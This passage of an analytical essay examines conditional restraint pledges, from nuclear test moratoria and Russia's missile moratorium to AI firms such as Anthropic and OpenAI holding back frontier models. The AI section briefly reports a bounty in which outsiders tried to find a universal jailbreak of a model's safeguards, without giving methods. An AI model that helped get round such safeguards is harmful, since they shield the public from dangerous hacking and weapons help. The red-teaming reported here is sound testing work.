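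On 10 June, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy declared that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He had sworn never to offer another uninspected pause, but this one covered only tests that other countries could detect from outside. The laboratories could still test underground, so their scientists would not be idle while waiting for a Soviet breach. The United States also gave up little, because it had finished its own atmospheric series the previous November.

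Khrushchev called Kennedy's speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a treaty in late July, and their governments signed it on 5 August, eight weeks after the speech. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it did not limit the number of underground tests.

The treaty was harder to leave than the pledge. China's first atomic test, conducted in the atmosphere in October 1964, would have released the United States from Kennedy's June pledge at once. Under the treaty, a country can leave only after deciding that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests and giving three months' notice. France and China never signed and went on testing in the atmosphere for years, but neither superpower resumed atmospheric testing in response.

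### Was 1963 a case of graduated reciprocation?

The year before, the American psychologist Charles Osgood had published a plan for winding down the Cold War in *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond with a step of its own choice. If the other side responds, the next step can be larger. If it doesn't, the first side still continues for a while, taking only steps that don't endanger its basic security and answering any aggression firmly.

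A threshold rule does not require this persistence. Osgood wanted it because he thought a suspicious rival would dismiss a single gesture as a trick. He was trying to change what the rival believed, which could be enough in the assurance game.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that the summer of 1963 had tested such a theory and that small, matched steps had worked. Soviet newspapers printed Kennedy's speech in full, the Soviets stopped jamming the Voice of America, and the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. The treaty followed within weeks, after five years of bargaining had failed to produce one.

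The timing is striking, but several other things had changed:

- **The talks were already arranged.** Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had been corresponding secretly, and Kennedy announced in the same speech that they had agreed to send senior negotiators to Moscow. The pledge cannot have caused an agreement that came before it.
- **The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides.** In October 1962 they had come close to nuclear war, and interest in a treaty rose afterwards.
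- **Khrushchev was quarrelling with China.** Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, thought he wanted the treaty partly to isolate the Chinese.
- **The subject was easier.** The United States had suggested a ban that left out underground tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962. It required no inspectors, so once Khrushchev gave up on a complete ban, the main obstacle disappeared.

Burr and Montford credit both the secret correspondence and the speech with easing tensions, which seems about right. The speech probably made it easier for Khrushchev to do something he had other reasons to do. The speech is much weaker evidence that a series of gestures can persuade a rival who does not already want an agreement. The steps also did not grow much larger. Underground testing became routine, and the superpowers used it to keep developing new weapons.

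### Gorbachev's pause, 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev put more of Osgood's theory into practice than Kennedy had. The Soviet Union stopped all its nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join it. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* reported that a private Soviet message that April had suggested the ban would lapse if the Americans did not join. The United States did not join, but Gorbachev extended the ban several times.

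Ronald Reagan's government kept testing during the Soviet pause. It argued that the United States needed tests for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, that nobody could yet verify a complete ban well enough, and that the Soviets had hurried through their own tests before stopping. The first argument is the serious one for conditional restraint. A government that believes it is in the situation game theorists call Deadlock would rather both sides test than both stop, so a rival's pause gives it no reason to stop.

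Gorbachev had reasons to continue the moratorium that did not depend on an American reply. American analysts concluded in *Gorbachev Extends Testing Moratorium, Hedges on Summit* that Soviet leaders thought the political benefits outweighed any military risk. He could point to messages of support from people in NATO countries and from the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania. The pause also brought a practical gain in 1986, when the Soviets let American scientists set up seismometers near their main test site in Kazakhstan after decades of keeping foreigners away.

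After more than 20 American tests, the Soviet Union prepared to end its pause. The *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee Resolution* (1986), a secret draft from December, set out how to announce that the pause would expire on 1 January 1987, including press conferences. It also gave officials a week to propose tests for the coming year. In public, the Soviet government said it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February.

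This time the Soviets named their trigger, waited for it and then resumed testing, without the deceit of 1961. This was partly because of the trigger they chose. The Americans were testing regularly, so Gorbachev could be almost certain that another test would come soon.

### The American law of 1992

The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990 and France announced a pause in April 1992. That autumn President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed an act of Congress that stopped American tests for nine months and then allowed a small number, mostly for safety, until the end of September 1996. After that the law prohibited all American tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", which would end the prohibition.

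Congress had written a threshold rule into law, which made it harder for a president to abandon. But a test of any size by any foreign state could end the ban, even if the test did not threaten the United States, and the law provided no way to restore the ban afterwards.

The allowed tests never took place. President Clinton extended the pause in July 1993 and said he would have the government prepare to test if another country tested. China tested that October. Clinton ordered preparations but held no test, and in 1996 he signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size. The treaty is still not in force because it needs ratification by the United States, China and several other countries.

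India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and North Korea did so between 2006 and 2017 (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*). The Indian tests were enough to lift the American ban. The United States has therefore had no such domestic law against testing for 28 years, and it has not tested since September 1992.

In 1958, 1993 and 1998, the United States could have used another country's tests as an excuse to resume its own, but each time it declined. It had less to gain from testing than almost any other country. It had held over 1,000 tests, compared with China's 45, and in the 1990s it began spending heavily on computer simulations to replace them. Experts told Losey (2025) that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and get a chance to catch up. Because the pause favoured the United States, a rival's test was a poor reason to end it.

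### Testing "on an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War to start testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". That reads like a matching rule, but he did not explain what the United States should match. Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for testing nuclear weapons, and that the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify what Trump meant. Some people thought he meant nuclear explosions, while others thought he meant missiles, which Russia had just been testing and which the United States tests regularly.

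Russia already had its own threshold rule. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin said Russia would not test first but would test if the United States did. Later that year Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty, saying it was mirroring the American position. Within a week of Trump's announcement, Putin asked officials for proposals on whether to begin preparing for tests. This was a measured step, since he did not know what Trump had ordered. It let Russia shorten its response time without breaking its promise.

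In February 2026 the United States gave a more specific reason for complaint. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of holding a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that China called the charge a pretext for American tests. The independent evidence settles very little:

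- The test-ban treaty's monitoring network picked up two tiny seismic events, twelve seconds apart. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs it, said they were far too small for anyone to establish their cause from these data alone.
- NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal consistent with an explosion, but said an earthquake could produce a similar one. It could neither confirm nor refute the charge.
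- Satellite pictures reviewed by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, were inconclusive, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*.

China's Foreign Ministry (2026) cited Floyd as saying that the network detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test. This is accurate but incomplete, and it makes his uncertainty sound like a finding that no test took place.

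The Americans say China muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. In rock, this can make a test look 20 to 40 times smaller, according to a 2012 study by the US National Academies that Liang cites. American officials now allege a 10-ton explosion. If that is the apparent yield, the real yield would have been 200 to 400 tons. On 30 September 2026, the US nuclear weapons agency set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to get better at recognising muffled tests (NNSA, 2026).

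The charge against Russia is older and vaguer. According to a contested American assessment from 2019, Russia had carried out secret tests. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, repeated the charge in October 2026 at a United Nations event whose American organisers called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that diplomats found his presentation confrontational.

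In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France proposed talks with Russia and China on better ways to detect tests of any size. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October that Washington was pushing for the two countries to visit each other's sites, though senior Chinese officials denied a related report that they had proposed visits themselves. In mid-November the state broadcaster RT reported in *Ульянов* (2026) that Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, had said Russia would respond if the United States or anyone else resumed testing. A year after Trump's instruction, Russia was still warning against American nuclear explosions rather than responding to one.

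### Why size matters

The bigger the explosion, the easier it is for other countries to detect it and the more the tester is likely to learn from it.

| Yield | What outsiders can detect | What the tester can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Megatons, in the air | Fallout and shock waves far from the site | Whether a new superbomb works |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton, underground | The global network should detect it above about 500 tons, unless the tester muffles it | Whether better or more compact fission designs work |
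| Under 100 tons | Perhaps a faint signal, if there are good records of earlier tests at the site | Safety, and simple low-yield weapons |
| Just enough for a chain reaction | Usually nothing | Safety, and data for computer models |

The National Academies' study describes the uses of smaller tests. Floyd (2026) gave the 500-ton figure in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, calling it a mere two to three per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs.

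Every other country learns of a large test within days, and none has to rely on a rival's intelligence service. A large test also matters enough to justify a response. False alarms are a serious problem with very small tests, because earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude. An unmuffled 500-ton explosion in hard rock registers at a magnitude of about 4, while the 2020 event registered at 2.75. Analysts therefore have about 18 times as many earthquakes to rule out at the smaller size.

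Inspectors could settle many of these cases by visiting the site, but the treaty doesn't give them that right until it comes into force. Without inspections, an accused country cannot easily clear itself, much as Germany could not in 1909, and a guilty country can deny the accusation at little risk.

The usual solution is to ban all tests. The five countries that negotiated the treaty as nuclear powers agreed that it prohibits any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. A total ban is a sensible promise because it avoids arguments about how large a test is too large, but it makes a bad trigger for resuming tests. A government could promise never to test at all and still say that only a rival's test above, say, one kiloton would release it from that promise. It would accept that the rival might get away with some small tests, which are worth much less than large ones.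 The negotiators of 1960 came close to a similar arrangement, with a treaty against larger tests and a temporary pause on small underground ones, before the Soviets shot down an American spy plane and the talks soured.

Trump's formula has no such floor. If the United States answered a suspected 10-ton test with an underground test of several kilotons, it would be acting on evidence that even a specialist Norwegian observatory found inconclusive. Seismologists could easily confirm the American test, and Putin has already said that Russia would test if the United States did.

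## Russia's missile moratorium, 2019 to 2025

Putin had already made a promise about missiles similar to the one about nuclear tests. In 2019 he said Russia would not deploy ground-launched intermediate-range missiles in a region until American ones appeared there. This simple threshold rule formally lasted six years, but Russia and NATO never agreed that Russia had complied with it at any point.

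### The treaty and the missile that ended it

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, according to NATO (2019). The United States first complained to Russia about a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2013. Russia admitted in December 2017 that the missile existed, but said the treaty allowed it because its range was under 500 kilometres. By early 2019, American intelligence agencies reportedly believed that it could fly more than 2,000 kilometres. They also reportedly believed that Russia had deployed four battalions, or just under 100 missiles, some within reach of NATO countries (Arms Control Association's *INF Treaty Suspension Opens the Door to New Missile Pursuits*). The treaty ended when the United States left it on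 2 August 2019.

### What Putin promised

Putin had first made the pledge that February, when both countries suspended the treaty. He repeated it three days after the treaty ended, saying in *Statement by the President of the Russian Federation Vladimir Putin* (2019) that Russia would not deploy such missiles "in any given region" until American-made ones "are deployed there".

Russia set a separate condition for development, saying it would begin a "full-scale effort" once it had reliable information that the United States had finished developing its own missiles and started producing them. This condition did not last long. The United States test-fired a ground-launched cruise missile on 18 August, and by early September Putin was saying that Russia would "of course" make such missiles but would not deploy them first, as RFE/RL's *Putin* (2019) reports. A single test flight did not show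 that US production had begun. Russia's defence minister had already announced in February that a ground-launched version of the Kalibr naval missile would be ready by 2020, according to OSW (2019), a Warsaw research institute.

NATO rejected the pledge in September. Its spokesperson, Oana Lungescu, called it "not a credible offer" because Russia had already deployed the 9M729, and said it would not become a real offer until Russia verifiably destroyed those missiles (TASS's *Russia’s proposed moratorium on missile deployment ‘not a credible offer,’ says NATO*). She added that NATO did not intend to put new land-based nuclear weapons in Europe. That left NATO free to deploy missiles with conventional warheads, the kind the United States was developing.

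Russia had its own complaint, which was that American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland, known as Aegis Ashore, use the Mk-41 launcher, which fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. The United States said the sites could not fire missiles at targets on land. But it used an Mk-41 for the August test, and Putin said this proved Russia right, according to Interfax's *U.S. missile test gives irrefutable evidence Americans violated INF Treaty*. The test showed that the launcher could fire a cruise missile from land, though not that the Romanian site had the equipment to do so.

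So each side could say that the other had gone first:

| | Russia's account | NATO's account |
|---|---|---|
| The 9M729 | Range under 500 km, so the pledge does not cover it | Range far over 500 km, and already deployed |
| Aegis Ashore sites | Able to fire banned missiles | Defensive only |
| Banned Russian missiles in 2019 | None | About 100 |
| Effect of a mutual moratorium | Keeps both sides at zero | Keeps Russia about 100 missiles ahead |

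By 2019 both sides knew that the 9M729 existed but disagreed about how far it could fly, so better intelligence about where the missiles were would not have settled the dispute. A conditional promise is worth little to a rival who thinks it was already broken when it was made. NATO would have been agreeing to hold back for as long as Russia did, when it believed Russia was not holding back at all.

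### The inspection offer of October 2020

A year later, Putin made another offer in *Statement by Vladimir Putin on additional steps to de-escalate the situation* (2020). He would keep the 9M729 out of European Russia if NATO kept formerly banned missiles out of Europe. Under his proposal, Russian inspectors could visit the Aegis Ashore sites, and NATO inspectors could visit Russian bases in Kaliningrad, a small Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to confirm that no 9M729s were there.

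This proposal was cleverer than the first because it named the 9M729, and so covered the missile regardless of its range. The two sides could have agreed to keep the missile away without settling whether it had violated the treaty.

The inspections were far too narrow, however. In Russia, they would have covered only Kaliningrad, which makes up less than half of one per cent of the country's European territory. *Russian Proposal to Limit (U.S.) Missiles in Europe*, an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), points out that a missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres or more could hit American bases in Germany from the main part of Russia. Inspecting all of European Russia would have been hard too, since the launchers are mobile and the missile might fit on more than one type. Russia could also have kept its missiles beyond the Urals and driven them back in a crisis.

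The wording was also awkward, because Putin offered to "continue" not to deploy the missile in European Russia. A government that accepted the offer would have seemed to concede that none were there. The American arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, called the proposal "a non-starter", while Britain, France and Germany acknowledged it without accepting or rejecting it (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *Russia Expands Proposal for Moratorium on INF-Range Missiles*).

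PISM advised NATO to make its own proposal, perhaps including a cap on missile numbers. A cap might have avoided the argument about who had deployed missiles first, because it would have depended on how many each side had at the time. The best chance of an agreement came in the winter of 2021–22, when Russia proposed a new version and the United States said it was willing to discuss limits and some form of transparency. Russia then invaded Ukraine, and the United States broke off the talks.

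### Launchers on exercise

The United States began taking suitable launchers abroad in 2023. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) describes most of the movements below.

| Date | American step | Did it meet Putin's condition? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | The Navy takes a launcher in a shipping container to the Danish island of Bornholm for an exercise | Doubtful: a brief visit by a launcher that had never fired a Tomahawk |
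| April 2024 | The Army sends Typhon, a ground launcher for Tomahawks, to the Philippines for exercises and leaves it there | Arguably, in Asia |
| July 2024 | The United States and Germany announce deployments in Germany from 2026 | No: a plan |
| July 2025 | Typhon and a hypersonic missile system take part in exercises in Australia | Arguably, in the Pacific |

Putin had never defined "deployed" or "region", and judging these cases required both definitions. The meaning of "region" mattered in the Philippines, whose northern tip is nearly 3,000 kilometres from Vladivostok. A Tomahawk flies about 1,600 kilometres, so the Typhon there threatened China much more than Russia.

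In November 2024, while its moratorium was still in place, Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Putin called this a combat test and said that further deployments would depend on what the United States did. Firing an experimental missile is arguably not the same as deploying it, but the launch was hard to reconcile with the purpose of the moratorium.

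On 1 August 2025 Putin said that mass production of the Oreshnik had begun. Three days later the Foreign Ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the pledge. TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium on deployment* quotes the ministry's statement that the situation was developing "towards the de facto deployment" of American missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific. This did not quite meet the pledge's condition, which was worded "are deployed", so Russia stretched the condition, as the powers that gave up the 35,000-ton battleship limit in 1938 had stretched theirs.

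The ministry also complained about the PrSM, a new American missile that had flown more than 499 kilometres in a test. The United States designed it for the HIMARS truck launcher, which several NATO armies own. Under the old treaty's rules, one such test would have made every HIMARS a banned launcher. Russia was repeating the Admiralty's error of 1909 by counting what the launchers might fire instead of what they carried.

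The pledge applied region by region, so even a clear American deployment in the Philippines would have freed Russia to respond only in Asia. American activity in Europe consisted of one exercise on Bornholm and a planned deployment in Germany, which the German defence minister said Washington was reviewing. Russia still acted in Europe, where Belarus was already preparing to host the Oreshnik when the moratorium ended. In December, Russia announced that the missiles were on duty in Belarus.

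### Did the pledge hold anything back?

The moratorium arguably did restrain Russia. Liang reports that Russia may have added one battalion of 9M729s to the four it had in 2019, which is slow growth for six years, especially for a country at war. Russia did not put a new type of intermediate-range missile into regular service until after the United States had begun moving launchers overseas. On this reading, the Kremlin wanted to keep American missiles out of Europe and held back some of its own in the hope that NATO would do the same. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov complained in June 2025 that the West had failed to appreciate this restraint, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia May End Moratorium on Intermediate-Range Missiles, Deputy FM Says* (2025).

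OSW took the opposite view within days of Putin's first announcement, calling the televised meeting where he made it "a political show". Putin also approved work on new missiles at that meeting. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher, argues in The Insider that Russia could never have credibly declared a moratorium, because the 9M729's range clearly far exceeds the old limit. PISM thought Russia's aim was to keep the 9M729 while dividing NATO over whether to respond to it.

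The cynical reading fits better, mainly because Russia gave up so little by making the promise. In 2019 the United States had no such missiles to deploy. Putin said in his August statement that Russia could meet the threat with the air- and sea-launched missiles it already had, and those can reach most of Europe. The evidence that Russia's arsenal grew slowly is also mixed. PISM's *NATO Deterrence and Arms Control Policy* says that Russia expanded its intermediate-range arsenal faster after the treaty ended. Nobody outside the Russian government knows how many missiles it would have deployed without the pledge.

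Russia had also helped bring about the trigger. The United States left the INF Treaty over Russia's 9M729 missile and was then free to build Typhon, whose deployments abroad Russia cited as its reason for ending the moratorium. China also strongly influenced the American decisions. Still, a government that breaks an agreement and expects its rival to respond can promise to wait for that response, then blame the rival for it. Khrushchev had planned to blame the West for ending the nuclear test pause in 1961, but the only Western tests he could point to were France's, whereas Russia in 2025 could at least point to some American launchers.

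Even a pretext can cause some delay, since a government has to wait until it has one. That delay may be the most restraint anyone got out of the pledge. Komersant Ukrainian's *The Russian Foreign Ministry explains why Russia lifted the moratorium* reports Ryabkov's explanation that Russia had to use such methods to "cool down overheated heads in some NATO capitals". He was describing a warning, and a moratorium is useful for that purpose only if a government can choose when to end it.

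### The offer to keep the New START limits

Seven weeks after dropping the missile moratorium, Putin made another conditional offer, this time about New START. That 2010 treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and was due to expire on 5 February 2026. Putin said Russia would keep to the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired if the United States did too and did not otherwise upset the nuclear balance.

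This offer had a much better starting point than the one from 2019. The treaty had given both countries the same numerical limits and counting rules, and a year's restraint would have been a small sacrifice for either. But compliance would have been hard to verify, because inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had stopped sharing data in 2023. Satellites can count missile silos and bombers, but they cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile.

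Trump said in October 2025 that the proposal sounded like a good idea, but no agreement followed. When the treaty expired, he called it badly negotiated and said it was being "grossly violated", so the two sides did not share even that better starting point. He wanted a new treaty, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington wanted a better deal that included China.

Lewis and Stein (2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*) mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. In February, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within New START's limits as long as the United States did. Six months later, Kommersant reported that the two sides were not talking and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have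 begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). By November, Russia and its allies had formally expressed regret that nobody had taken up Russia's offer to keep the New START status quo (Sputnik, 2026, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*).

The United States objected to Putin's offer partly because it did not cover China. If the United States promised to stay at 1,550 warheads for as long as Russia did, China could keep building while Russia complied. Britain had faced a similar problem in 1889, when it measured its navy against two others at once.

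Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They named no steps towards limiting arsenals and, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), set no timetable. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But that morning Trump had told Fox News that China would stop its build-up if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". If Trump described China's position correctly, it is also a conditional offer, and it would require the United States to give up more than half of its military stockpile of roughly 3,700 warheads.

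## Staying behind the public frontier: Anthropic's early releases and OpenAI's charter

According to Trump, China wanted the country with more weapons to make cuts first. AI companies have sometimes gone further and tried not to lead. In 2022 Anthropic held back a chatbot that was more capable than any available to the public, and in 2018 OpenAI had promised to help a careful competitor build artificial general intelligence first.

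Anthropic's decision depended on the public frontier, the most capable AI available to the public. A company's best internal model may be months ahead of that frontier.

### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, when it had about 50 employees, and used the model for safety research. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for Time, reports that Amodei knew a release could make the company rich and famous but decided against it because he feared setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the race began.

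Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. It had explained its thinking the week before in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company wanted large models to study but did not want to speed up everyone else, so it left most of its capabilities work unpublished. It was deploying Claude now because "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller".

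In practice this was a threshold rule triggered by competitors' products. Anthropic could check whether the threshold had been met by using those products, so there was no detection lag. But the products were a poor guide to what competitors had built. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and kept it private for seven months, so for much of the time that Anthropic was trying not to start a race, its main competitor already had a stronger model it hadn't released.

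Anthropic also told the public about its restraint only afterwards, so OpenAI had no offer to respond to. Anthropic could achieve at most a delay, which lasted about three months. Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" in a February 2026 interview. He had told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". He compared his position to the prisoner's dilemma.

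### What had Anthropic promised?

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and described the largest version as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". It added that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. Some people thought this broke a promise and argued about it on the forum LessWrong, under the post *Anthropic release Claude 3 claims greater than GPT 4*.

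The evidence for a promise comes from private conversations with Amodei. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first funders, came away believing that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", in the words of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The writer Gwern Branwen, who talked to Amodei in late October 2022, similarly understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research, release only second-best ones, and wait for someone else to raise the level of publicly available models before catching up. Claude 1 and Claude 2 both fitted that policy.

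Nobody in the dispute produced a written promise by Anthropic not to push the frontier. One of the harshest critics conceded that, to the best of their knowledge, the company had never publicly said it wouldn't. An Anthropic employee wrote that the strategy had always seemed looser than that, and was to think carefully about when to release and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety. The employee added that by 2024 the company's limits came from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied its progress to its own safeguards rather than to anyone else's models.

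The critics also pointed to a leaked investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Branwen saw no contradiction, since a company can be far ahead in private and still sell the second-best product. Others doubted that investors had put in billions on those terms.

Claude 3 may not have advanced the frontier. Anthropic mainly compared it with the original GPT-4, which was by then a year old. A newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, did better than Claude 3 on every benchmark for which both had scores, and Anthropic acknowledged the higher scores in a footnote. One forum member tested the models on 267 word puzzles from The New York Times, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 to Claude 3's 27.3. Claude 3 probably did lead on one hard science test that nobody had yet given to GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic may therefore have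 kept its promise not to advance the frontier, if it made one, even though it advertised Claude 3 as an advance.

Anthropic never gave a clear answer about the promise. Amodei and nine senior colleagues told Perrigo that spring that they saw no conflict between being cautious and selling one of the most advanced models. Amodei argued that finding out how dangerous AI is requires building and studying powerful systems. That is a reason to be at the frontier, but it doesn't establish what he had told people in 2022.

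Moskovitz and Branwen remember much the same thing, so Amodei probably did describe an intention of this kind. It is less clear whether he meant it as a commitment. The statement could not have worked as a conditional promise to competitors, because he made it to funders and acquaintances. It also included no way to measure "meaningfully", so even the people who relied on it could not agree whether Claude 3 was a breach.

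### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic was again ahead with an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not release the model to the public, but would give it to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations to find and fix flaws in important software.

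This resembled 2022, but this time Anthropic made wider access conditional on safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It mentioned competitors mainly as a reason to hurry, because they would soon have similar models and might be less careful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the company's formal safety policy did not require it to limit access.

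| Date (2026) | What happened | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff begin using an early version | It had passed a 24-hour safety review |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get access | Its hacking skills make a public release too risky |
| 28 May | Anthropic predicts a wide release within weeks | "Swift progress" on safeguards |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations | Defenders must prepare before rivals catch up |
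| 9 June | Anyone can use Fable 5, a model of the same class | The safeguards are now robust enough |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends access | A US government directive |

The May statement comes from Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). The government later lifted its restrictions.

By Anthropic's account, competitors had not caught up by 9 June. The company said Fable 5 beat OpenAI's and Google's models on every benchmark, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A week earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had predicted that many other companies would have models of this class in 6 to 12 months. If Anthropic had still been following its 2022 practice, it would have waited for those companies to catch up before releasing the model.

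On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. Seven days later it released Fable 5, probably because it had settled for strong but imprecise safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how Fable 5 hands most questions about hacking, biology and chemistry, including many harmless ones, to a weaker model. Outsiders seeking a bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that switches off the safeguards altogether. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

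Anthropic alone decided when the safeguards were good enough, and it had other reasons to release the model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, points out that the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week before. OpenAI was also probably not far behind, since it was already limiting its own hacking-capable models to vetted users. The original delay can be viewed cynically too. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that a company whose model beats its rivals' loses little by holding it back, and gains publicity.

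Even so, the sequence fits Anthropic's explanation better than it fits a rule about rivals. The company named safeguards as its condition in April and went ahead while it still claimed to be in the lead. It has kept the distinction since. Late in 2026, only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.2, while the public got the same model with safeguards, under the name Fable 5.2.

### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

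OpenAI worried in its 2018 charter that the last stage of AI development would become a race with no time for safety. It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it expected the promise to apply, as a rule, once the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

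The promise in OpenAI's charter reverses a threshold rule, because a rival's progress starts the restraint instead of ending it. If the leading project believed the promise, it could slow down for safety without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it. The promise also covers development, whereas Anthropic held back only a release in 2022.

It is very hard to tell when the charter's trigger has been met. Well-informed people's forecasts of a project's chance of success within two years differ widely, and the charter does not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". The other project must also get close before OpenAI does, but two projects can both have a better-than-even chance at the same time. If OpenAI is one of them, it can reasonably argue that the clause does not apply. The promise, like a lead rule, is therefore weakest in a close race.

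The charter doesn't say who judges whether its conditions are met, so OpenAI decides. Anthropic, for example, presents itself as the careful company, and in the benchmark table in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on every test with scores for both. OpenAI could still reply that Anthropic is not close to AGI, not careful enough or not really ahead, and nobody has the authority to overrule it.

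OpenAI would also find the promise hard to keep. It would have to stand down after years of spending, when it may be close to success itself, and the charter also commits it to staying on the cutting edge. A guaranteed share of the winner's profits would make standing down easier, but OpenAI left all such terms for later. A competitor that wanted OpenAI to stand down would have a reason to exaggerate its own progress.

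OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared them with the charter and found no mention of stepping aside. OpenAI now describes itself as "a much larger force in the world" and promises to be open about when and how its principles change. It also expects it may have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could mean a joint pause, but it does not commit OpenAI to yielding to anyone. Desmarais takes the omission to mean that the old promise is over. The charter, including the clause about stepping aside, was still on OpenAI's website that August, so its formal standing is unclear.

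### Does it pay to come second?

A company has some selfish reasons to let a competitor go first. It can learn from the competitor's accidents while the competitor takes most of the blame. Governments may also react most strongly to whoever goes first. For example, the American directive affected Anthropic's new models three days after their launch.

The main public-spirited reason to stay behind the public frontier is that releases help imitators. ChatGPT showed investors what was possible, and they put large sums into the whole industry. Competitors can also copy a released model. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to copy Claude by training competing models on its answers, which is called distillation.

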